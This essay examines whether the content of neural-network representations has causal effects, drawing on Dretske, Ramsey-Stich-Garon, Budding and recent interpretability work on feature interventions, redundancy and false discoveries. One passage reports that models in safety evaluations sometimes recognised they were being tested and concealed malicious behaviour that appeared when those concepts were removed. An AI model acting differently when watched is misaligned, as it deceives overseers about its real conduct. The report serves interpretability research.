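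Something that has a meaning can cause an effect without its meaning playing any part. Dretske's example is a soprano who breaks a glass with the pitch and loudness of her voice. In the version that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes from his 1988 book, the meaning of her pleas "is irrelevant to their having this effect". Dretske thought that meaning does matter in some other cases, and that it has to matter causally if it is to explain behaviour.

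The soprano can sing other words to the same note, so the pitch is easy to separate from the meaning. The value of f is harder to separate from what f represents, because training has tied high values of f to passages about bridges.

### Identical weights, different histories

The argument against content having effects starts from the fact that what something represents can depend on its past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph is a picture of whichever twin stood in front of the camera, although the other would have produced the same print.

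Suppose one team trains the toy network on engineering reports to detect bridges over water, and another team trains a copy of the same design on dentists' notes to detect dental bridges. By chance, the two networks end up with identical weights. Both then process a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, f rises to 5 in both, and both answer "yes". If content depends on history, the first network is right and the second has misclassified the Golden Gate as a dental bridge. A third network might have the same weights without any training, because its random starting weights happened to match. On this kind of theory, its f represents nothing because it has no training history.

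The three networks have the same weights, so they give the same output for every input. They differ in what f represents, but that difference has no effect on their outputs. *It Is What You Think* connects this kind of worry with the rejection of action at a distance, which suggests that a thing's causal powers depend only on how it is here and now. A network's history can affect its output only through its weights.

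This is a more serious problem for content than the exclusion argument was for f. f can't change while the activation h stays fixed, so one could reply to that argument that f's being 5 and h's being (3, 4) are a single event. But content can apparently vary while everything inside the network stays the same, so it is hard to identify content with anything inside the network.

The argument does not work against theories on which content depends only on a network's present organisation, because on those theories identical networks have identical contents. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, objects that a similar argument about minds relies on an assumption about neural structure for which we have no good scientific evidence. That objection is hard to apply to a chip, because engineers designed its structure and know what it is.

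### What set off the answer and what set up the network

Dretske's own solution distinguishes two causes of behaviour. When someone presses a button and a doorbell rings, the press is the *triggering cause*. The electrician's earlier work is the *structuring cause*, because it explains why pressing that button rings a bell rather than opening the garage. Dretske treated meaning as a structuring cause. An internal state comes to control behaviour because it indicated something useful during learning, and that fact explains why the state now has the effects it has.

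In the toy network, the triggering cause of Tuesday's "yes" is the passage, or the activation it produced. The structuring cause is the training that made high values of f lead to "yes". The answers of the bridge network and the dental network then have the same triggering causes but different structuring causes. Both networks give the same answers, so their histories don't explain any difference in output, but they do explain how each network came to give those answers.

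A single step of training shows how bridges get into this story. Suppose the last layer's weights are (0.5, 0.7) and a passage produces h = (3, 4), so f is 1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3. Someone has labelled the passage "bridge", and training aims for a value of 5 on such passages. A common rule changes each weight by a small rate, say 0.01, times the shortfall, times the number that the weight multiplies:

- change to the first weight: 0.01 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.021
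- change to the second weight: 0.01 × 0.7 × 4 = 0.028

The new weights, (0.521, 0.728), give f = 4.475, which is closer to 5. The rule uses the label and the activation, not whether the passage mentions a bridge. A passage about a bakery with the same activation, mistakenly given the same label, would have changed the weights in the same way. But most of the labels were assigned because the passages mentioned bridges, so those mentions indirectly helped cause the weights. In a language model, the next token in the training text serves as the label.

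This connects meaning to behaviour, but more loosely than Dretske wanted. If every training passage about a bridge also mentioned a river, the same labels would have produced the same weights whether f came to mean "bridge" or "river". The training history is then less specific than the meaning it is supposed to give f. Also, the past correlation between f and the labels is what shaped the network. One can define f's meaning in terms of that correlation, but then "f leads to 'yes' because it means bridge" is only a short way to describe the training.

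Like the stored weights, the structuring cause is the same in every run after training, so it can't explain why a model mentioned San Francisco in one reply and not in another.

### Whether an intervention can change a content

Interventionists defend the causal relevance of content more directly. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla (2012) defends it within an interventionist theory and rejects the widespread view that a digital computer manipulates symbols only according to their form. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16am, he calls the claim that computation is sensitive to syntax but not semantics an "ungrounded philosophical dogma". His *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018) defends the same approach to causal explanation in scientific psychology.

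Rescorla's approach is easy to apply to trained networks, though they are not his topic. For the toy network with its actual history, the variable can be what its state represents on this occasion, either that the passage mentions a bridge or that it doesn't. To change this variable, a researcher has to move f across 3, which also changes the answer. So the answer depends on the content in the way that interventionists require. The example of the three networks instead changes the history and keeps f the same.

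This test is too easy to pass. Suppose a researcher has a wall chart that shows values of f above 3 in red and the rest in blue. As long as the chart stays the same, the only way to change the colour that corresponds to the network's state is to move f across 3, which changes the answer. By this test, the answer therefore depends on the chart's colour. Nobody would accept this, because repainting the chart doesn't change the answer. But changing the network's history while keeping its weights doesn't change the answer either. Anyone who thinks content affects the answer has to explain why repainting the chart shows that the colour is irrelevant, while changing the history doesn't show the same about the content.

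A possible explanation is that the history led the network to respond to high values of f as it does, whereas the chart had no effect on the network. That seems right, but it relies again on Dretske's structuring causes, so it has the same limits.

### When content depends on use

In some theories, what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it. Geiger, Harding and Icard, for example, require that a state carry information and that the system use it. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that theories of representation have largely converged on these two conditions.

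On such a theory, content is less detached from a network's behaviour, because having a certain content partly consists in having certain effects. The bridge and dental networks use f in the same way, so this part of its content is the same in both. But the part that distinguishes bridges over water from dental bridges still depends on history or surroundings, and still makes no difference to the output.

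The part of the content that depends on use has a different problem. If representing a bridge partly consists in making the network say "yes", then the content can't do much to explain the "yes". Beebee raised this difficulty about soporific pills. It is less serious when a state has many effects. A feature in a language model might affect answers about San Francisco, translations and captions, and a researcher could identify the feature's content from some of these effects and use that content to explain the others.

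A related defence concerns what counts as the computation. Suppose a device receives two voltages and produces one:

| Inputs | Output | Output if medium counts as 1 | Output if medium counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 | 0 |
| low, high | medium | 1 | 0 |
| high, high | high | 1 | 1 |

If low inputs count as 0 and high inputs as 1, the device computes OR when a medium output counts as 1 and AND when it counts as 0. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir discusses a similar device that controls an arm. Whether it makes sense to explain the arm's movement by OR or by AND depends on how the device is connected to the sensors and the arm. *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* (2026) uses the fact that one physical state can realise several formalisms to argue that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive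 to it.

The example shows that the device's internal physics doesn't determine which function to cite, but the wiring of the arm favours one function, and that wiring is just as physical as the device. In a language model, the later layers have the same role as the arm. They may determine which values of a feature count as "active", but not whether the feature is about bridges or only about the word "bridge".

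Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that comes closer to testing whether what a feature represents affects the output. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers first check whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, classifies the subject as plural. If it does, they shift the activations towards "singular" without changing the other information in them. If the model then produces a singular verb, they have some evidence that it made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural.

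This is good evidence about which vehicle led to the error. But it doesn't show that content was involved unless a theory of content already implies that the vehicle *should* track the subject's number. Without such a theory, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge, nothing distinguishes a representation from a causal mediator, which can't misrepresent anything.

### The dispute over beliefs in connectionist networks

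In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers had a similar argument about connectionist models, the small neural networks that some psychologists proposed as models of the mind. They argued more about whether such networks contain separate meaningful states that could have effects than about whether meaning has effects.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that ordinary thinking about the mind assumes *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs are separate states, each with a meaning and each able to cause behaviour or other beliefs. In their example, Inspector Clouseau has two relevant beliefs, that the hotel in the village has shut for the season and that no train is running in the morning. The butler says he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on the morning train. If Clouseau infers that the butler is lying,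 we assume that he may have used either belief or both, and that there is usually a fact about which he used.

To show that a network might not work this way, Ramsey and his co-authors trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills". After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and no one part of the second network held the extra fact. Every weight was involved in judging many propositions, so Ramsey and his co-authors argued that it made no sense to ask whether the stored representation of one proposition had contributed to a given answer.

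They concluded only that if human memory works like these networks, and the networks describe psychology itself rather than how the brain implements it, then beliefs do not exist. They offered no argument that memory does work this way.

They also considered three ways in which a network might contain separate beliefs after all:

- The network may store each proposition separately in a way that nobody has noticed, as a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete it on its own. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one.
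- The belief may be the pattern of hidden activation that a proposition produces. They replied that people keep thousands of beliefs while not using them, whereas a network has one pattern at a time and has it only while it processes the input.
- The belief may be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They replied that all these dispositions come from the same weights, so one can't be at work while another is idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can.

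Others questioned the premise about ordinary psychology, because explaining people's actions by their beliefs may not commit anyone to a view about how the brain stores those beliefs. Egan, who discusses the argument in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which don't stop existing when a science leaves them out of its theories.

Learned features now provide some evidence for the hidden code. In one run, a bridge feature can be active while a feature for French is not, and researchers can change either one and see whether the output changes. Questions like the one about Clouseau therefore make sense for features. But most features correspond to concepts, such as hotels, rather than propositions, such as that the hotel is closed. A network could have a feature for every concept in "Dogs have fur" and still not store that fact separately. So features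 weaken the claim that networks have no separate meaningful states, but they don't show that networks have beliefs.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) is about knowledge of facts and draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of *tacit knowledge*. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaving in line with the rule, but less than having it written down in a database. If the way a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs fits both a rule about ear shape and a rule about pupil shape, its behaviour on those pictures doesn't establish which rule it knows.

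Davies set three conditions. In Budding's example, a network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description:* the inputs and outputs must mean something. Here they are sentences and names of cities.
- *Causal systematicity:* inputs that share a meaning must lead to their outputs through a common mechanism. All sentences about the Eiffel Tower, for instance, should depend on one internal component. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail.
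- *Syntactic structure:* those inputs must share some property that engages the common mechanism.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition, because a word produces a different pattern in each context. For example, "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in activation space, which may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

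Budding's case for causal systematicity relies on experiments from 2022 by Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of the language model GPT-J. An edit might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the sentences share a mechanism. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit should have affected only the sentence it was made with.

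Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over, and others had side effects. Another team found that edits in other parts of the model worked about as well, so a successful edit may not show where the model normally stores the fact.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't show that meaning has effects. The conditions only require the network's causal structure to match a pattern of meanings in its inputs and outputs. Budding follows Davies in not requiring the shared mechanism itself to have a meaning. A model could therefore have tacit knowledge in this sense even if vehicles, not their meanings, caused everything it did. The account does explain why meanings predict the model's behavior so well, since inputs with the same meaning pass through the same mechanism.

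### Whether models trained on text represent the world

All this assumes that a feature in a language model can be about a bridge. A model trained only on text has never encountered a bridge, so its features might represent only patterns in text. Bender and Koller argued in 2020, according to Millière and Buckner, that such models can't learn linguistic meaning because their training lacks the necessary connection between language and the world. Titus argued in 2024 that sensitivity to statistics explains the models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning.

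Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some internal states of language models can represent the world. They hold that such a state must carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training must have selected it *because* carrying that information helped the system.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information is there because people write about the world they live in, so their text reflects it. The connection is indirect, as is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. Selection is harder to establish, because training on text prediction rewards a model for predicting words whether or not they are true. Here they mainly appeal to fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model more helpful and accurate. If a state persists through this training because it helps the model give true answers, its success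 depends on how the world is.

Millière and Buckner suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in a closed domain such as a board game. In the best-known example, researchers could read the positions of Othello pieces from the activations of a model trained only on lists of moves. When they changed the activation for one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work, which Millière and Buckner also describe, suggests that the model relies on many local rules of thumb rather than one consistent representation of the board.

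A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causal links won't produce understanding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly distinguish having content from understanding language or having a mind. Another commenter asks how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until its internal states guide it successfully. This objection is better because it suggests that, under the theory, very simple machines may have states with content.

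The theory also has an unstated consequence for causation: ordinary training could change what a feature represents without changing anything the feature does. Suppose a model has a bridge feature before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning for accuracy leaves the weights that carry it unchanged because they already improve it. The feature may have represented only a pattern in text before, and it now represents bridges, but the same activation still has the same effect on the next layer. This is the argument about identical networks again, without the need for a fluke.

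Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may be partly alien, meaning they don't match any human concept. If so, a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" could be only an approximate translation. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about representation. They argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and selection-based theories of representation, but they find the evidence on whether the models have minds inconclusive.

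### What behaviour can add

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that researchers can identify a model's beliefs, desires or intentions mainly by looking inside it. Many studies of belief train a probe to separate true sentences from false ones. But a probe that succeeds may be detecting whether experts widely believe a sentence rather than whether it is true, since most sentences that meet one condition also meet the other. Some probes trained on plain statements did badly on the negations of those statements, which suggests that they were not detecting truth.

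Even a reliable probe for truth might detect acceptance instead of *belief*. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to be reasonably consistent, so it passes many of the tests for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because belief depends on the evidence across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference.

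They propose to start by studying the model's behaviour while varying its training and instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover flight. Researchers would still study the model's internals, but would base their hypotheses on its behaviour.

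This is good advice for choosing between labels such as "bridges" and "rivers", but behaviour has limits as evidence. A network that has memorised its answers and one with a shared mechanism can behave alike on every test, though Budding points out that interventions inside the networks can tell them apart. The bridge network and the dental network are harder to distinguish because their internals are also the same, so any difference in content can be detected only from their histories.

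### Which claims survive if content is idle

If contents have no effects of their own, most of what researchers say about features can still be true, but some of it needs care:

| Claim about the toy network | If content has no effects |
|---|---|
| The high value of the bridge feature caused the "yes" | Can be true, because it is about the vehicle |
| The answer was "yes" because the passage mentions a bridge | Can be true, because it is about the input |
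| Training made high values of f lead to "yes" because they went with mentions of bridges | Can be true, because it is about the network's history |
| The network made a mistake because f was high for a passage with no bridge in it | Can be true, but only the high value had an effect, not its being a mistake |
| The answer was "yes" because f represents bridges | False if it means that the representing did something beyond all of the above |
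| The concept of a bridge caused the "yes" | Can be true if "concept" means the vehicle, and false if it means the content |

Content could still be useful for explanation. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes an account of computation on which a state carries information if an interpretation assigns it a content. On this account, an adding machine's physical states represent numbers under a suitable interpretation, and we need that interpretation to see that the machine adds, even though the numbers don't cause its wheels to turn. Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that content is sometimes part of a scientific theory and not just a gloss on it, and that it can be part of a causal explanation of how a cognitive system works. Someone who thinks content causes nothing could accept this, if something can be part of a causal explanation without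 producing the effect.

Suppose researchers label f "bridges" but it tracks rivers. Lowering f still turns a "yes" into a "no", because the network never uses the label. But the researchers will wrongly expect f to be low for a passage about a river with no bridge and high for one about a railway bridge over a dry valley.

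## What intervention experiments show about which features are causes

A wrong label gives researchers wrong expectations about when a feature will be active, but they can still test whether the unit behind the label affects the output. In language models, they do this by amplifying, removing or swapping features and comparing the replies. Suppose that a model mentions San Francisco while its bridge feature is active. Experiments on the feature could support three different claims:

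- The feature *can* change the reply, because at some other value the model would say something else.
- The feature *did* lead to the mention of San Francisco in the original run, when nobody was interfering.
- The feature is the right thing to name as the cause, rather than a neuron, a group of neurons or some other direction.

Most experiments directly test only whether a feature can change the reply. The other two claims need more evidence than people usually give.

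### From the Golden Gate Bridge to circuit tracing

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for two kinds of evidence for each feature they presented. The first was that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 examples per feature fit the feature's label, and examples with high feature values were rated as fitting well. The second was that changing the feature's value changes the model's output. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet constantly mentioned the bridge and described itself as the bridge.

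So the feature can change the replies. But no ordinary text gives it a value anywhere near that high, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the model produces ordinary replies.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, tested more specific predictions. The researchers drew graphs of which features contribute to which in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and grouped related features by hand to keep the graphs readable. They built the graphs with a more interpretable substitute for the model, so each graph was only a hypothesis about the model itself. They tested these hypotheses by activating, inhibiting or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graph.

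In the best-known case, the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph has a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence that the features affect the answer than a change of subject would be. Damage to the model might produce any wrong answer, but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had substituted.

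### Swapping concepts that a model could put into words

Anthropic researchers took a different approach in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. The direction measures how disposed the model is to say that token, either now or later in the text. To find it, they calculate how a tiny change to one layer's activation would change the final layer:

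J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t)

The average covers a thousand prompts and every position t′ from t onward. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final activation into logits gives one direction per token. In the toy network with a logit of 2f for "yes", a small increase in h1 raises the logit by 1.2 times that increase, and a small increase in h2 raises it by 1.6 times. The direction for "yes" is (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way as v. These slopes are the same for every passage in the toy network, but in a real model they vary with the prompt, and averaging them shows what the model is generally disposed to output.

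To swap two concepts, the researchers measure the activation along both directions, exchange the two values, and leave alone everything at right angles to both. The toy passage with the activation (5, 2.5) has a value of 5 along the bridge direction v and 2.5 along the French direction u = (0.8, −0.6). Exchanging them gives

2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.5, −1)

Now f is 2.5 and the answer is "no". Both activations have a length of about 5.6, so the change in the answer can't be explained by the addition of a very large vector. The intervention is only guaranteed to preserve length exactly when the two directions are at right angles, and the lens's directions may not be.

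The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few of these directions can jointly describe. In a summary of the work, Anthropic says that once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also says that these patterns causally mediate the model's performance on such tasks despite being smaller than other patterns in the same activations, so a feature's size is a poor guide to how much it matters.

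When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. An intervention that simply damaged the model should have made its writing worse too.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing what features do in ordinary runs, because the researchers only removed feature values that came from the model's own processing. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. After training, concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space in these contexts, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

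The paper also reports that "panic" appeared in the J-space during some safety evaluations. On its own, this shows only that the model was in a state that disposes it to say "panic", not that the state affected what it did. There is better evidence that "fake" and "fictional" affected behaviour. They sometimes appeared when a model recognised that it was being evaluated, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed.

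### When either of two features would have been enough

Removing a feature can fail badly as a test of whether it mattered in a particular run, even though it seems the natural test. Suppose the toy network has a second feature, k, that is high when a passage mentions a toll plaza, and the network answers "yes" if either f or k is above 3. Tuesday's passage mentions both a bridge and a toll plaza, so f is 5 and k is 4.

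| Change to the run | f | k | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Remove f | 0 | 4 | yes |
| Remove k | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | no |

When either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers who remove one feature at a time will therefore conclude that neither had anything to do with the answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this problem biases interpretability research in a predictable way. Most of the field's causal methods test whether the output would have been different without some component, so they miss all the causes when several are each sufficient.

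One remedy is to remove features in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. With 300 active features there are 300 single removals, 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. Another remedy, which needs fewer runs, is to remove k first and then test f. With k removed, the answer depends on f but still not on the French direction u, so the test can tell a spare cause from an idle feature. However, the test examines a run in which k was 0, whereas k was 4 on Tuesday.

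In other cases the second route starts working only after the removal, like the backup neuron that adds 4 when f is too low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who called this kind of self-repair the "hydra effect". In that work, removing components that looked causally important did not change a model's behaviour because other pathways did the same job.

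Researchers can guard against this by freezing the rest of the network at its original values. If the backup neuron stays at 0 while f falls to 1.4, the total is 1.4 and the answer becomes "no". This shows that f supplied the whole total in the normal run. However, researchers have to know which components to freeze, and the network would never go through the altered run on its own.

Redundancy also seems common in real models. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, because the model recalls facts by several paths. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a model with at least two routes for using the fact that a text is in Spanish. One supports automatic processing of the language, and the other lets the model report the language and reason about it. The intervention disrupted only the second route. A test of whether the model could still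 process Spanish might have led researchers to conclude that the feature did nothing, while a test of its reports alone might have led them to conclude that the model no longer registered the language.

A feature that can change outputs in general can also have no effect on the output of a particular run. If a passage has an f of 1 and a k of 4, the answer is "yes" because of k. Raising f to 5 would turn a "no" into a "yes" on a passage about a bakery, but that doesn't explain why the first passage got a "yes".

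### Features that act through other features

A search for features that change the final output can miss the steps leading to those features. Mueller's example comes from Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a numbered list of 1, 2 and 3. Earlier work by Marks and colleagues had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their circuit diagram showed nothing leading to this feature because their method left out features that affected only other features.

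Mueller ran the same method again to explain the value of the layer 3 feature instead of the predicted token. This revealed a chain in which features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, features in the next layer detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in the layer after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features for commas and narrows to features for commas in lists of numbers. The new diagram also contained features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. A search that kept every such local dependence would soon produce a diagram too large to read.

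The two diagrams together aren't enough to show that the number detectors caused the "4". Dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next, as the examples of the insult and the blocking neuron showed. Mueller cites a sufficient condition from Joseph Halpern for when it does. If A affects B and B affects C, then C depends on A when A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B.

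A single neuron or feature rarely meets this condition, since many others influence B and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream at one layer is a better candidate, because all the information has to pass through it, but nobody can read a list of thousands of numbers as a concept. Chains of arrows are therefore least reliable for the units that are easiest to understand. This is less of a problem for someone who cares about production rather than dependence, since on Hall's view production is transitive, but they still have to show that each arrow stands for production.

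### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid even with modest changes. Suppose that every passage about a bridge gives the toy network an activation within a distance of 2 from (4, 4), and that two such passages produce (6, 4) and (4, 6). Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (6, 6). No bridge passage produces this activation, because it is about 2.8 from the centre, even though each number occurs separately in bridge passages.

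Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of single coordinates will produce some activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also checked three common methods on real models: shifting activations by the average difference between two groups, replacing them with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. The worry is even clearer for stronger interventions, and Grant's team cites work by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

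Whether this does harm depends on what the researcher wants to show. Moving the toy activation from (3, 4) to (5, 2.5) leaves f at 5, so it does not undermine a claim about the answer, even if no passage produced the new activation. But the two products that the last layer adds change from 1.8 and 3.2 to 3 and 2, so a researcher measuring how much each neuron contributed would get the wrong result.

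The more worrying cases involve pathways that are normally inactive. For example, the toy network might answer "oui" instead of "yes" to French passages because a separate neuron detects French words. Another neuron, left over from training, also switches the answer to "oui", but only when the value along the French direction u is above 10. No passage raises this value above 4. A researcher who sets it to 30 will see "yes" turn into "oui", as predicted, and may conclude that u is why French passages get that answer. The experiment correctly shows that u can change the output, but this conclusion is wrong because u has no effect on any ordinary run.

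Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which an intervention makes to a network without visibly affecting its behavior on the test inputs. These changes might later affect its behavior on untested inputs.

An interventionist can accept all this by restricting the causal claim to values that the network normally reaches. Woodward's theory already evaluates such claims within a range of circumstances, so "raising u leads to 'oui'" can be true above 10 and false below 4. Swaps between real runs are better than large amplifications, but they can still produce unnatural activations, as the example of (6, 6) shows. Grant's team suggests adding a penalty during the search for a feature's direction, so that altered activations stay close to natural ones. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without making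 the swaps less accurate. The team presents it as a first step toward a solution.

### Several explanations of one small network

A feature that contributed to an output in the original run may still not be the right cause to name. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They trained very small networks on logical tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

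One task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute it. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then outputs 1 if either is true. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they are different hypotheses about what happens inside the network.

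In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in more than one place. They then looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and interpreted the neurons in them. Many parts did the task perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

Any algorithm will fit if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated maps. Here the maps only had to assign groups of neurons to the steps of the algorithm, so limiting the maps doesn't fully prevent the problem. The small size of the task may be partly responsible, because XOR has only four inputs, and so 16 combinations of a base and a source, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. But a language model has vastly more components to choose from, and researchers can't list all the candidates.

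Méloux and colleagues consider the view that we may not need a unique explanation. If two explanations both allow researchers to predict and control the network, a pragmatist can use either. This is enough for engineering, but it doesn't show that a particular feature is *the* cause. Philosophers of science also accept that one phenomenon can have several explanations that serve different purposes, but the explanations in this experiment had the same purpose and level of detail, and they identified different internal steps as leading to the output. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and the proposal that an explanation should pass several complementary kinds of test.

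Autoencoder units have a similar problem. The activation (5, 2.5) is 5 units along (1, 0) plus 2.5 units along (0, 1), but it is also 5 units along v plus 2.5 units along u. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions, so preferring shorter descriptions doesn't decide between them. Joshi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder provides one set of units that rebuilds the activations well, which doesn't show that the set is unique. The directions from the Jacobian lens have the same problem because they outnumber the activation's dimensions.

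### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a scientist tests 100 regions that don't respond to the photographs and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about five will pass.

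*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 IMDb film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing, several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can find some information about the words "wonderful" and "dreadful". Sparse autoencoders can also find units in random transformers that look interpretable, perhaps because they pick up structure already present in the text. In both cases, the activations contain information that the network does nothing useful with.

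Most of these examples involve reading activations rather than changing them, and interventions are a better guide to what a network uses. But interventions can also produce false discoveries, since causal abstraction can find algorithms even in random networks. Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the result for the trained network is clearly better. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They call it a very low bar, and both XOR algorithms could pass it even though they are incompatible.

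They also recommend treating an explanation as an estimate with a margin of error. If a different sample of texts or random seed would have led to another feature, researchers should say so, just as they report a range along with a single number in a medical trial.

### Neurons or directions

In late 2026, a public dispute began over which units to name. Cammarata argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early because they had misinterpreted the evidence for superposition. In one famous example, a car feature in an image network seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network had stored the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination.

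This is a good causal argument. If nothing later in the network uses a direction, that direction does not cause the output, even if it correlates closely with cars. Cammarata argues that the image network's other confusing neurons mostly resulted from flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

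Some responses that seem unrelated also have a shared history. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two separate functions.

Other work from the same period tests neurons by intervention:

- Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
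- Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. They removed a neuron, then put back the values that a model predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that they could have repaired in this way. The result applies to high neuron values, which had most of the effect on later layers.
- Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing circuits directly between neurons, without training an autoencoder first.

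The experiment by Tigges and colleagues tests a neuron's label and its causal role together. If the label had been wrong about when the neuron is active, the values predicted from it would have repaired little of the damage.

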